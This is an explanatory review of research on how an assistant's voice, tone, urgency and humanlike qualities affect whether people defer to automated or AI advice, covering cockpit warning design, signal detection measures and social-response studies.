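# How voice, tone and perceived authority affect deference to AI advice

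## Deference, compliance and over-reliance, and how they are measured

Deference to a machine means letting its advice replace one's own judgement, whether or not the advice is right. Researchers have studied it since talking alarms were first installed in aircraft, mostly within human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Their findings are now relevant to conversational AI, which can give advice aloud on almost anything. Companies choose how their assistants sound, including their pitch, tone and apparent confidence. It is hard to establish whether those choices lead people to follow advice they should have questioned, partly because researchers measure "following" in several different ways.

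Whether it makes sense to comply immediately with an automated warning depends on the setting. Suppose a pilot is descending through cloud, and a ground proximity warning system computes from the aircraft's height and its rate of closure with the terrain that a crash may be seconds away. A recorded voice in the cockpit calls "Pull up!" Airlines train crews to climb at once and look for the reason afterwards. This makes sense because a needless climb wastes a little fuel, while failing to climb when necessary can kill everyone on board.

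Suppose someone at home has had a stomach ache since the morning and asks a voice assistant what to do. A calm voice replies that the pain will probably pass and suggests an antacid and a night's rest. This person has time to look up the symptoms or ring a nurse. The advice may be fine, but the pain may also have moved to the lower right side, a common sign of appendicitis, and the person may not mention it because the answer sounded so certain.

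The pilot and the patient both defer if they do what they are told. The pilot's deference reflects good training. Whether the patient's deference is good or bad depends on whether the advice is right, which the patient had some chance of finding out.

### Voiced assistants in late 2026

Exchanges like the one about the stomach ache are now ordinary. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), though that figure includes people who dictate a question and then read the answer. The voice model can process sound while it speaks, so a user can interrupt it, and it says "mhmm" while the user talks. It passes harder questions to a larger model in the background. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways*, reports that the GPT-6 models have been able to power ChatGPT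 Voice since September, and that it works with email, calendars and an agent system for longer tasks. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects voice to become the main way people use AI.

Amazon's Alexa+ drew tens of millions of people during early access and has since opened to all customers in the United States. By Amazon's count, users made three times as many purchases as before. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) describes a telephone agent that handles patients' routine calls on its own, including appointments and requests for repeat medication. These tasks are clerical and do not involve advising on treatment.

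Other companies can build on the same technology and decide how it sounds. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) introduced a model that lets developers set tone, pace and conversational style in a written instruction and choose from a wider range of voices and accents. These choices, together with a name and a claimed role, make up an assistant's persona.

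Prosody is the pitch, pace, loudness and intonation of speech, as distinct from its words. The pitch a listener hears depends mostly on the fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds open and close. In conversation, adult men typically speak at about 85 to 180 hertz (cycles per second) and women at about 165 to 255, so the ranges overlap slightly. Listeners rely most on average fundamental frequency to judge a speaker's sex, Goodman notes in *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, a 2024 dissertation. Synthetic speech also sounds older when it is lower and slower. Experimenters who raise a voice's pitch to make it sound more urgent may therefore also change the listener's idea of who is speaking.

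### Misuse, disuse and trust

Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard terms in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the hazard is, and when a hazard is rare enough, even a good detector gives mostly false alarms. A third term, abuse, describes designers and managers automating a job without regard to how this affects the people who work with the automation.

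Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gives examples of both over-reliance and under-reliance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit. With advice, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice or failing to check it when one should. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, which is much harder than just being sceptical.

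Alarm researchers use "reliance" more narrowly. Meyer distinguished it from compliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. In a small aircraft with a warning for carburettor ice, a pilot who turns on the heating when the warning sounds is complying. A pilot who leaves the heating off without checking for ice, because the warning is silent, is relying. The same pilot might comply often but rely little, or the reverse. False alarms are a reason to comply less, and missed ice is a reason to rely less.

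Each response has a matching error. Mosier and colleagues, whose definition *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, call it a commission error when people wrongly follow an automated aid. Taking the antacid on bad advice is an example. An omission error occurs when people miss a problem because the system did not detect it. Both are forms of automation bias, which means using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself.

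Errors of omission are easier to overlook in a conversation because there is no bad instruction to notice. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, describes a hypothetical follow-up conversation in Somali after an operation, in which the system misses a red flag. After a pleasant conversation with no warnings, a patient could reasonably conclude that nothing is wrong.

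Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. In the sequence they borrow from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on is more trouble than it is worth. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance. Lee and See conclude that trust guides reliance without fully determining it.

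### What researchers measure

The easiest measure to collect is a rating of how urgent a warning sounded or how much the listener trusts an assistant. Stated intentions are almost as easy to collect. Goodman gave 150 younger and older adults written scenarios describing symptoms and had them hear four synthetic voices advise on where to seek care. Participants said how likely they were to rely on each recommendation, then rated their trust in the voice. This is a reasonable way to learn how voices strike people, but the participants didn't have the symptoms and didn't have to pay for a clinic visit or worry about whether to go.

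Ratings and intentions cannot stand in for behaviour because, as Lee and See's sequence shows, other factors can intervene between an attitude and an act. Someone may find a warning very urgent and still finish the task in hand first, and someone who doubts an assistant may follow it because checking is a nuisance. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, an experiment with students on a visual detection task, recorded what people did and found that they kept responding to warnings that carried no valid information until the end of the experiment, which questions about trust would not have revealed.

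Some researchers study what people do outside the laboratory. Cotte and colleagues, in work that Xi (2026) summarises for the medical news site *2 Minute Medicine*, looked at what patients intended to do after an AI symptom check and what care they actually sought. These data make it possible to see how well intentions predict behaviour.

Response time is closer to behaviour. It suits the cockpit, where the right action is known in advance and delay is dangerous. It is ambiguous for the person with the stomach ache, because a fast "yes" may mean that they know the subject or that they have stopped thinking about it.

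Researchers can measure deference by having participants answer a question, receive advice and answer again. For numerical questions, they often compute the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moved divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 160 has a weight of 0.6. A weight of zero means the advice had no effect, and a weight of one means the person adopted it outright. This measures deference well, but it counts moves towards good and bad advice the same unless the experimenter separates them.

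Measuring over-reliance mainly requires separating acceptance of correct advice from acceptance of wrong advice, because an average of the two can hide the harm that wrong advice does. The experimenter includes some wrong advice among the right and reports how often people accept each. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a test of computer alerts, found that correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%.

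### A worked example

In an invented example of how a persuasive voice could affect deference, an assistant gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. A person who reads the advice accepts 90% of the correct advice and 40% of the incorrect advice. When the same person hears it in a persuasive voice, they accept 96% of the correct advice and 60% of the incorrect advice.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, offers a way to answer. Assume that every piece of advice strikes the person as more or less plausible. Right advice seems more plausible on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the person accepts anything above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It measures how well the person tells right from wrong. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative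 to the midpoint between the averages, and a negative value means a leaning towards acceptance. If H is the share of right advice accepted (the hit rate) and F the share of wrong advice accepted (the false acceptance rate), then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. For text, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25), or 1.53. For voice it is 1.75 − 0.25, or 1.50. The simple formulas assume that plausibility is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong advice, which real data may not respect.

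| | Text | Voice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted | 90% | 96% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.53 | 1.50 |
| Criterion, c | −0.51 | −1.00 |
| **Advice right in 80 of 100 cases** | | |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 84.8 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 | 12 |
| Right advice rejected | 8 | 3.2 |
| **Advice right in 50 of 100 cases** | | |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 68 |
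| Wrong advice accepted | 20 | 30 |
| Right advice rejected | 5 | 2 |

Sensitivity has hardly changed. The listener tells right advice from wrong about as well as the reader does, but accepts more of both.

When the advice is right in 80 cases out of 100, this raises the number of correct decisions from 84 to just under 85. An experimenter who reported only accuracy would say that the voice made no difference or helped a little. In a sense it did help. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best cut-off for advice this good is a criterion of about −0.92, so the reader was slightly too suspicious and the listener was close to ideal.

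Treating the two mistakes as equally harmful is a large assumption, though. The voice prevents about five needless rejections and adds four accepted errors, so it does net harm once an accepted error is more than 1.2 times as harmful as a needless rejection. In the antacid case, an accepted error might be far more harmful, although rejecting correct advice to go to hospital is also serious. Hussein proposes, in an untested framework, that a missed red flag could block a health system's deployment even if its average performance is good. The example shows why someone might want such a rule.

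If the advice is right only half the time, total correct decisions fall too, from 75 to 68, and accepted errors rise from 20 to 30, although the person's habits have not changed. That accuracy is low but plausible. Goodman cites a 2015 audit which found that 23 symptom checkers gave accurate advice on where to seek care in 57% of cases. Those tools are long out of date, but even a much better assistant will often be wrong on some subjects, and a user who got into the habit of accepting its advice on easy questions may do the same on those subjects.

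A voice could also make listeners worse at spotting mistakes. If it had left acceptance of right advice at 90% and raised acceptance of wrong advice to 60%, d′ would have dropped to about 1.0. One plausible reason to expect this from speech is that listeners can't look back over it as they can with text. Dubiel, Daronnat and Leiva (2022), in *Conversational Agents Trust Calibration*, point out that spoken explanations quickly overload a listener, and they suggest sending the details to a nearby screen. A screen would help someone who cannot hold the argument in mind long enough to find the flaw, but it might do little for someone who can see the flaw and still feels inclined to go along with the voice.

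Experimenters need to test a lot of wrong advice to tell whether a voice changes how much advice people accept or how well they distinguish right advice from wrong. If one person gets only 20 wrong answers in each condition, the difference between accepting 40% and 60% of them is four answers, which could easily be due to chance. Experimenters therefore need many participants or many planted errors, and they need to publish the acceptance rates for both correct and incorrect advice so that readers can tell which effect the voice had.

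## The view that a voice should match the hazard

The persuasive voice in the worked example sounded just as persuasive when the advice was wrong. People who design warnings would call that a fault in the voice and fix it by making the tone vary with the danger. They don't consider an urgent tone underhand, because it conveys true information quickly, which helps a pilot if the ground really is close.

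Urgency mapping is the principle that the more serious a hazard is, the more urgent its warning should sound. Hellier and Edworthy's 1999 paper, *On using psychophysical techniques to achieve urgency mapping in auditory warnings*, describes the principle as well established. It arose because the alarms in airliners made emergencies harder to handle.

### Why cockpits began to speak

Some airliners of the early 1980s had as many as sixteen warning sounds. Patterson reviewed such systems for Britain's aviation regulator in *Guide lines for auditory warning systems on civil aircraft* (1982) and found most of the sounds too loud. The horns on the Boeing 727 exceeded 100 decibels, about 20 more than necessary. When a routine manoeuvre was about to set off a loud alarm, a crew member might sit with a finger over the cancel button. In *Auditory warning sounds in the work environment* (1990), Patterson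 quotes a pilot whose stall warning went off during a quiet night flight. The noise left the pilot "frightened numb for several seconds" and looking for a way to silence it, when the aircraft needed attention.

Having no warning sound can be worse. Patterson also describes a passenger helicopter that descended into the sea while its pilots were searching for land in fog. They missed a flashing light that meant they were too low. Helicopters had no warning sounds at the time, and according to the accident report, one would almost certainly have saved the flight.

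Adding a new sound for every hazard doesn't work either, because people have to learn what each one means. When Patterson's group taught ten cockpit warnings to people who had never heard them, the listeners learned the first four to six quickly and then slowed down. Speech avoids most of this learning, because a crew already knows what "Pull up!" means. A spoken warning can also identify the fault and give the corrective action, as Defence Research and Development Canada's *Defence researches audio warning in the cockpit* (2016) points out.

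Speech in a cockpit is slow and hard to talk over, and it competes with the radio and the crew's conversation. Patterson therefore limited its use, following a scheme that airlines, crews and manufacturers had agreed on. In an emergency, the crew would hear a distinctive sound and then a few key words. For an abnormal condition, which is less pressing, they would hear a shared alerting sound and then a full phrase. Advisory information would get a soft sound and no speech. The sound conveyed most of the urgency, and the words were there to prevent confusion. A conversational assistant usually has only its voice to convey urgency and prevent confusion.

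Patterson's prototype warning also changed over time. It began at moderate urgency, played again, and was followed by a spoken message. It then became quieter and slower so that the crew could talk, and returned in its most urgent form only if nobody had corrected the fault. Patterson started gently because most cockpit warnings were either false or the result of normal procedures. He also suggested a panel on which the crew could indicate what they thought was wrong. If they chose the wrong problem, the urgent version would return at once.

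### Alarms with the wrong urgency

The best argument for urgency mapping is that listeners hear every sound as more or less urgent, whether or not the designer intended it. Patterson found that some low-priority alerts, including the one for an incoming radio call, pulsed faster than warnings requiring immediate action and so seemed more urgent.

Arrabito, Mondor and Kent, in *Perceived Urgency Of Non-Verbal Auditory Alarms In The CH146 Griffon Helicopter* (2001), tested what happens when designers don't deliberately set an alarm's urgency. They played five alarms from the Griffon, a Canadian military helicopter, to 25 of its pilots and 50 non-pilots. Participants rated each sound's urgency from 0 to 100 without being told what it signalled. They rated the emergency locator transmitter most urgent, followed by low rotor speed and then an incoming radio call. They rated the alarm for flying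 too low least urgent, about as urgent as the alert for an encrypted message.

The pilots then ranked the situations by urgency. Arrabito and colleagues found no significant correlation between those rankings and the ratings of the sounds. They cite a similar result from operating theatres, where anaesthetists' ratings of alarm sounds did not correspond to the clinical urgency of the events that triggered them.

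Defence Research and Development Canada later reported that the warnings that sounded most urgent to the Griffon pilots were the least important ones. The published ratings don't show a complete reversal, since the alarm for low rotor speed, a serious problem in a helicopter, ranked second for urgency. Even so, a set of alarms is badly designed if the crew hears a radio call as more urgent than a warning about the ground.

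### Putting numbers on urgency

To fix such a set, a designer needs to know how much to change each sound. Hellier and Edworthy (1989), in *Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, developed a way to measure this with twelve psychology students. The researchers built short bursts from a 200-millisecond pulse of sound and varied one feature at a time. In one experiment, seven bursts differed only in the gap between pulses, which ranged from 950 to 9 milliseconds.

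The students first heard the bursts in groups of three and picked the most urgent and second most urgent in each group. Seven of these trials compared every burst with every other. The students then rated each burst from 0 to 100, where 100 was the most urgent sound they could imagine. They were told to give a burst twice the number of another if it seemed twice as urgent.

The researchers fitted these numbers to Stevens's power law, a formula that the psychologist S. S. Stevens had proposed in 1957 for relating physical quantities to sensations:

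U = k × Sⁿ

In the equation U = kS^n, U is the perceived urgency, S is the physical feature (pulses per second, say) and k is a constant that depends on the units. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log U = log k + n log S, a straight line with slope n. If the line is steep, a small physical change produces a large change in urgency. To double the urgency, a designer must multiply the feature by 2^(1/n).

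Straight lines fitted the data almost perfectly, but each was fitted to only seven averages, and averaging hides differences between listeners. The exponents were 0.69 for the number of repetitions, 0.61 for speed and 0.49 for overall length.

Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis (1991), in *Improving auditory warning design*, studied a wider range of features, including pitch, harmonic content, rhythm and melody. They used the results to design 13 warnings and predict how urgent each would seem. Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993), in a second paper also called *Improving auditory warning design*, used the power law again to scale four features: speed, pitch, repetition and inharmonicity. An inharmonic sound has component frequencies that are not whole-number multiples of a common base, which makes it harsher.

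*Encoding Urgency in Legacy Audio Alerting Systems* (Brock, Ballas and McFarlane, 2005) reports that the two largest exponents in the 1993 study were 1.35 for speed and 0.502 for repetition. Speed therefore needs the smallest proportional increase to make a warning sound more urgent. Suppose a warning pulses three times a second, repeats its pattern twice and has a pitch of 200 hertz. To make it sound twice as urgent through speed alone, a designer would multiply the pulse rate by 2 to the power 1/1.35, or 1.67, which gives five pulses a second. Using repetition alone would take about four times as many repetitions, or eight instead of two. Pitch and inharmonicity had smaller exponents, so each would have to increase more than fourfold, which would put the pitch above 800 hertz.

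These figures are less exact than they look. The exponent for speed more than doubled between the 1989 and 1993 studies, from 0.61 to 1.35, although the studies shared two researchers. The rating scale may be one reason, because a scale that stops at 100 leaves listeners little room at the top, which flattens the line. *An Investigation into the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings* (Hellier, 1991) compared several rating methods and recommended either letting listeners choose their own numbers or having them match urgency to another sensation.

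The formula also did not fully predict the effect of combining features. Hellier and colleagues made 27 bursts by combining three levels each of speed, repetition and pitch, with each step meant to add the same 30% to the urgency. The predicted order correlated strongly with the order that listeners gave, but pitch affected the ratings more than speed or repetition did. Under the power law, a 30% rise in urgency takes a 21% increase in speed but at least a 69% increase in pitch, so listeners may have noticed the pitch changes more.

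A rough ordering of sounds by urgency is still useful. Brock and colleagues needed one for a US Navy workstation whose buzzer sounded continuously until the operator responded. Operators had reportedly cut its wires. The hardware could only switch the buzzer on and off, so the team varied the timing. Ten listeners ranked five new patterns by urgency, and their ranking correlated at 0.9 with the predicted one.

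### From pulses to speech

All of those exponents come from beeps and buzzes, but there are reasons to expect something similar from voices, since alarmed people tend to speak faster and at a higher pitch. Harshness may work in the same way. *Nonlinear phenomena make animal calls alarming for human listeners* (Terrade, 2025) examines irregularities such as sudden jumps in pitch, which often occur when an animal forces air hard through tense vocal organs. A harsh voice in an animal or a person is therefore often a sign of real strain. A speech synthesiser can produce the same sound without any strain, so the designer has to make sure that it accompanies real danger.

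In *Perceived Urgency in Speech Warnings*, Weedon, Hellier and colleagues (2000) tested whether synthetic speech could reproduce the urgency of a human voice. Speakers read out signal words, single words such as "Warning" that introduce a hazard, in an urgent, a non-urgent and a monotone style. Listeners rated the styles differently for urgency. The researchers then measured the acoustic differences between the recordings and built synthetic versions with those differences. The synthetic words varied in urgency as predicted, and only a few acoustic features were needed to produce the effect.

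The choice of word also affects how urgent a warning seems. *Comparing Speech and Nonspeech Warnings* (Edworthy, Walters and colleagues, 2000) tested the words "Deadly", "Warning" and "Note" and three non-speech warnings of high, medium and low priority, each in three versions that differed in how urgent they sounded. Both the warning's priority and the version people heard affected the ratings. People rated speech and non-speech warnings about equally urgent overall, but the non-speech ratings covered a wider range, so a designer who needs several distinct levels may do better with tones. A larger follow-up study by Hellier and colleagues (2002) again found that both the word and its delivery mattered.

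A designer of spoken advice chooses both the words and the voice, and the two can contradict each other. An assistant could describe a dangerous symptom in a soothing voice, or a trivial one in an alarmed voice, and the listener would have to decide whether to believe the words or the voice.

Park and Jang (1999), in *Effects of Synthesized Voice Warning Parameters on Perceived Urgency*, applied the power law to speech. Ten native English speakers and ten Koreans who had studied English for over ten years heard a synthetic car warning about an oil leak and judged its urgency by writing a number and drawing a line of matching length. The exponent for speech rate was 1.687. The exponent for pitch was 0.879 for the native speakers and 1.057 for the Koreans, who were more sensitive to pitch.

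| Feature | Exponent | Multiply by this to double urgency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Non-speech pulses (Hellier and colleagues)** | | |
| Speed | 1.35 | 1.67 |
| Repetition | 0.502 | 3.98 |
| Pitch | Below 0.502 | More than 3.98 |
| Inharmonicity | Below 0.502 | More than 3.98 |
| **Synthetic speech (Park and Jang)** | | |
| Speech rate | 1.687 | 1.51 |
| Pitch, native English speakers | 0.879 | 2.20 |
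| Pitch, Korean speakers | 1.057 | 1.93 |

Speed again affects perceived urgency more than pitch does, but a designer can raise it only so far. A voice speaking at 160 words a minute would have to reach about 241 to sound twice as urgent, which is faster than anything Park and Jang tested. Raising the pitch instead could change who seems to be speaking, since a male-sounding voice at 113 hertz would have to rise to about 249 for the same effect, near the top of the usual range for women. Park and Jang tested one phrase in a quiet room, so these figures may not apply to longer advice.

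Earlier research cautioned that a voice that sounds too human may lead listeners to think the device understands more than it does. In 1981, the US Department of Defense proposed that synthetic speech should sound distinct from human speech. Companies that sell conversational assistants have instead made them sound more human, as with the "mhmm" in ChatGPT's voice mode.

Nearly all of this research relies on ratings of urgency, although the aim is often to change what people do. Kobayashi, Hamada and Akagi studied evacuation announcements and argue that they should sound as urgent as the danger warrants while staying clear enough to understand. This seems reasonable, since a calm announcement of a coming flood is misleading.

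### Applying the view to an AI adviser

By extension, an AI assistant's tone should match both the stakes and the certainty of its advice. It should sound urgent when delay is dangerous and tentative when the advice may well be wrong. By this standard, a developer who gives an assistant the same warm, confident manner for every answer repeats the mistake Patterson found in cockpits, where the alarms had a single mode whatever the problem.

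A tone that tracked certainty could help people a lot. A hypothetical assistant answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and sounds firm on 60 and tentative on 40. Its user accepts every firm answer and checks every tentative one, catching any mistakes. If 57 of the firm answers are right, the user accepts three wrong answers. If tone is unrelated to accuracy, the user accepts about 12 wrong answers with the same amount of checking. In signal detection terms, the first tone improves the user's sensitivity, while the second only makes them more trusting on some occasions than on others.

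The stakes can also be high when certainty is low. If the person with the stomach ache has a one-in-twenty chance of appendicitis, the assistant should sound unsure about the diagnosis but quite firm about getting the pain examined. A good doctor does this easily, by being tentative in one sentence and definite in the next. A persona with a fixed level of confidence can't do this, and neither can a system that makes its whole answer more urgent.

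The more serious difficulty is that somebody has to know the hazard level before a voice can match it. Aircraft engineers decide in advance that a terrain warning outranks a radio call, and the warning system then works from measurements. It may still give false alarms, but its designers can count how often that happens and choose the tone accordingly. An AI assistant gets questions that nobody has ranked, and it has to estimate the danger from whatever the user mentions. It often has no good estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

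If the person with the stomach ache leaves out the telling symptom, the assistant may wrongly judge the risk to be low and answer in a calm voice that matches its estimate. Urgency mapping would then make things worse, because the calm voice would give the person one more reason not to check.

Designers could avoid part of this problem by borrowing Patterson's categories. They could list symptoms that always need prompt attention, such as chest pain, and have the assistant use a firm tone for those regardless of its own estimate. That would work for dangers that someone has anticipated and the user reports. For everything else, the tone can be only as accurate as the assistant's judgement of its own reliability.

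## The view that voices trigger social deference

People might also defer to a voice simply because it sounds like a person, even if it gives them no information about the hazard. On this view, people apply to talking machines the habits they learned from talking to each other, such as being polite and not contradicting someone who seems to know more, even though they know they aren't talking to a person.

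Someone with a stomach ache can easily ignore a web page that says the pain will pass, but would find it harder to tell a friendly nurse on the telephone that she is wrong. Some people would put up with a bad answer to avoid contradicting her. If a voice assistant feels even slightly like the nurse, its user may let poor advice stand for the same social reason. Matching the tone to the hazard wouldn't fix this, because people can be reluctant to contradict a hesitant voice too.

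### Computers as social actors

Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University developed the idea in the 1990s by repeating social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. They summed up their results as "computers are social actors" (CASA). *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the early findings. People rated a computer more highly when experimenters told them it was their teammate, and they preferred computers that flattered them.

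Nass, Moon and Green studied computer voices in *Are Machines Gender Neutral?* (1997). Forty participants each used three computers. The first was a tutor that read out facts about technology and about love and relationships in a recorded male or female voice. The second gave them a written test. The third, also with a male or female voice, gave a mostly positive assessment of the tutor. The male and female voices spoke the same words.

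Participants thought the female-voiced tutor taught love and relationships better, and technology worse, than the male-voiced one. They found the female-voiced assessor less friendly than the male-voiced one, and they thought more of the tutor when a male voice praised it than when a female voice gave the same praise. When the experimenters asked afterwards, participants agreed that the voices made no difference to the computers and that stereotyping a machine would be ridiculous.

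If people respond socially to a machine while sincerely denying it, reminding them that an assistant is only software may not help much. But this evidence comes from a small sample of forty people, who only gave ratings and never had to decide whether to act on what a computer told them.

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the evolutionary explanation given by Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves. They argued that brains evolved fast, automatic responses to social behaviour because, until very recently, anything that behaved socially was alive, and usually human. A few decades of computing is too short a time for evolution to change these responses, so Reeves and Nass expected everyone to respond this way, regardless of their experience with computers.

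Anuschka Schmitt, who studies conversational AI at the London School of Economics, puts more weight on learning. In LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025), she appeals to stimulus generalisation, the tendency to respond to something new as one has learned to respond to similar things. On this account, people have spent their lives listening to human voices, so they respond to a synthetic voice as though it were human. The more lifelike the voice is, Schmitt argues, the more they overestimate what the system can do. She and her colleagues based this explanation on a review of earlier research and real-world cases, and did not run a new test of it.

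The two explanations lead to different predictions. An evolved reflex should persist however much experience people have with computers, whereas a learned habit can fade as they discover that talking devices don't take offence. But a learned habit should also get stronger as synthetic voices become more human-like.

Synthetic voices now sound very much like human ones. Dessa, a speech model that the payments company Block previewed in October 2026, laughs in mid-sentence and murmurs along while the user talks. In *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, Croucher (2026) argues that a robotic voice used to protect people by making it obvious that they weren't talking to a person. Developers have dropped verbal signals too. Nass and Moon once listed the fact that a computer doesn't call itself "I" among the ways users know it isn't human, and Apple's guidance for Siri advised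 against personal pronouns. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) points out that current language models do say "I".

### From a voice to a mind

A voice triggers social deference only if it suggests a mind and the listener believes that mind is competent and well-intentioned. Contradicting it must also feel so rude, or so likely to make the listener look foolish, that they go along with advice they would otherwise question.

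In *Mistaking Minds and Machines* (2016), Schroeder and Epley tested whether a voice suggests a mind. They had people read or hear the same text and asked whether a human or a computer had created it. People who heard it were more likely to say a human. A silent, subtitled video of someone performing the text did not have this effect, and a voice without natural changes in pace and intonation didn't either. The flat synthetic voices of earlier decades may therefore have had little effect, while current ones could have a large one.

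In an earlier paper, *The Sound of Intellect* (2015), Schroeder and Epley found that evaluators, including professional recruiters, rated job candidates as more intelligent, thoughtful and competent when they heard a candidate's pitch than when they read it. This happened even when an actor read out what the candidate had written. Adding video to the sound made no difference.

These experiments are the best support for the view because they changed only how the words reached people. But the recruiters knew they were judging human beings, and the participants in the 2016 study had to guess whether a text came from a human. Users of a voice assistant already know it is a machine, and it is much less clear that a lifelike voice makes them trust it.

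### From a mind to trust

Haresamudram and colleagues recruited 800 people for an online experiment on this. Each participant watched a three-minute video of a user planning a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was either a loudspeaker or a humanoid robot and had one of four male voices: a basic text-to-speech voice from a Mac, a more advanced AI-generated voice, a real man's voice, or the man's voice edited to sound robotic. So many participants complained about the edited voice that the researchers left it out of their main analysis.

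The voice clearly changed how humanlike Otto seemed. On a five-point scale, the AI-generated voice scored 0.30 higher than the basic one, and the real voice scored 0.41 higher. The researchers then measured trust in Otto both as a person, with questions about competence, benevolence and integrity, and as equipment, with questions about functionality, helpfulness and reliability. Voice had no statistically significant effect on either measure.

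The result for trust in Otto as equipment narrowly missed statistical significance, though, with a p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. The median trust score in most groups was already 6 out of 7, so a better voice had little room to raise it. Otto also made no mistakes in the video, and viewers didn't have to act on its advice. The study is decent evidence that a more human voice doesn't automatically bring more trust, but it doesn't show whether such a voice would make people more likely to accept an assistant's mistake.

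Larger bodies of evidence point the other way. Haresamudram and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, one covering 78 studies of robots with about 6,000 participants, and the other covering 108 samples of people using robots, chatbots and other AI, with about 11,000 participants. Both found that humanlike design increased trust. They pooled many humanlike features, including faces and bodies, so neither isolates the effect of a voice.

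The conflict may be partly a matter of arithmetic, because effects shrink as they pass along a chain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a lifelike voice strengthens the impression of a mind by 0.6 standard deviations. Suppose also that each standard deviation of that impression raises trust by 0.4, and each standard deviation of trust raises deference by 0.3. If the voice has no other influence, the effects multiply:

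rise in trust = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

rise in deference = 0.24 × 0.3 ≈ 0.07

An experimenter comparing two groups of 200, roughly the number who heard each of Otto's voices, would miss the rise in trust about a third of the time. Detecting the rise in deference with 80% probability would take about 3,000 people per group. So every link could be real, and the effect on any one decision could still be tiny.

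A voice might lower people's guard by being pleasant, without making the system seem any more competent. For *Sounds Good and Feels Better*, a paper in *Information & Management*, Andrew Chen and colleagues surveyed 277 users of voice assistants. The University of Kansas described the results in an October 2026 announcement, *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*. Users who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk in it and were less inclined to give it up. Humanlike qualities did not reduce perceived risk directly. Chen adds that the effect is not linear, and that perceived risk falls even more as people grow more comfortable. The announcement gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much this matters.

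Chen's team used structural equation modelling, which tests how well a proposed set of causal paths fits the correlations in a survey. The method can't establish the direction of causation, and people who already like their Alexa may describe it as more human because they like it. The survey also asked about security, but someone can stop worrying about who is listening without becoming more willing to believe medical advice.

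Some evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that a likeable voice simply stops people from thinking critically. NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests* reports that people enjoyed voice assistants more when they could relate to the assistant's personality. Neuroscience News' *Siri and Alexa Reimagined* reports that those people were also better at resisting persuasive misinformation.

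*Tool or Social Actor?* (Klein and Utz, 2026) surveyed AI users four times, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. In any one survey, people who saw AI more as a social actor than as a tool also tended to find it more credible, and enjoyment and perceived intelligence partly explained the link. Those factors did not link credibility to whether people mainly spoke or typed. Changes within the same person over time did not support the proposed sequence. Some people may be more inclined than others to see AI as both sociable and believable, whatever it sounds like.

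A chatbot's conversational style may matter more than its voice. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes research by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which users trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong. If a conversational style is enough to increase trust this way, adding a voice may have little further effect.

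### The cost of disagreeing

The idea that contradicting a machine feels rude goes back to an experiment that Nass and colleagues published in 1994. People tend to give kinder opinions of someone when that person is the one asking. The experiment tested whether they would do the same when a computer asked them to evaluate it.

Each participant read 20 facts about American culture on a computer and then took a 12-question test. The computer told everyone that they had answered eight questions correctly, and it praised its own teaching. Participants then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. With ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, a gap of roughly 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind.

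Heyselaar repeated the procedure with 132 people, whose average age was about 23, and found no gap between the two groups, which both gave an average rating of 5.7. A sample of that size could miss a small effect, perhaps up to 0.3 standard deviations, but the result rules out an effect close to the original in size.

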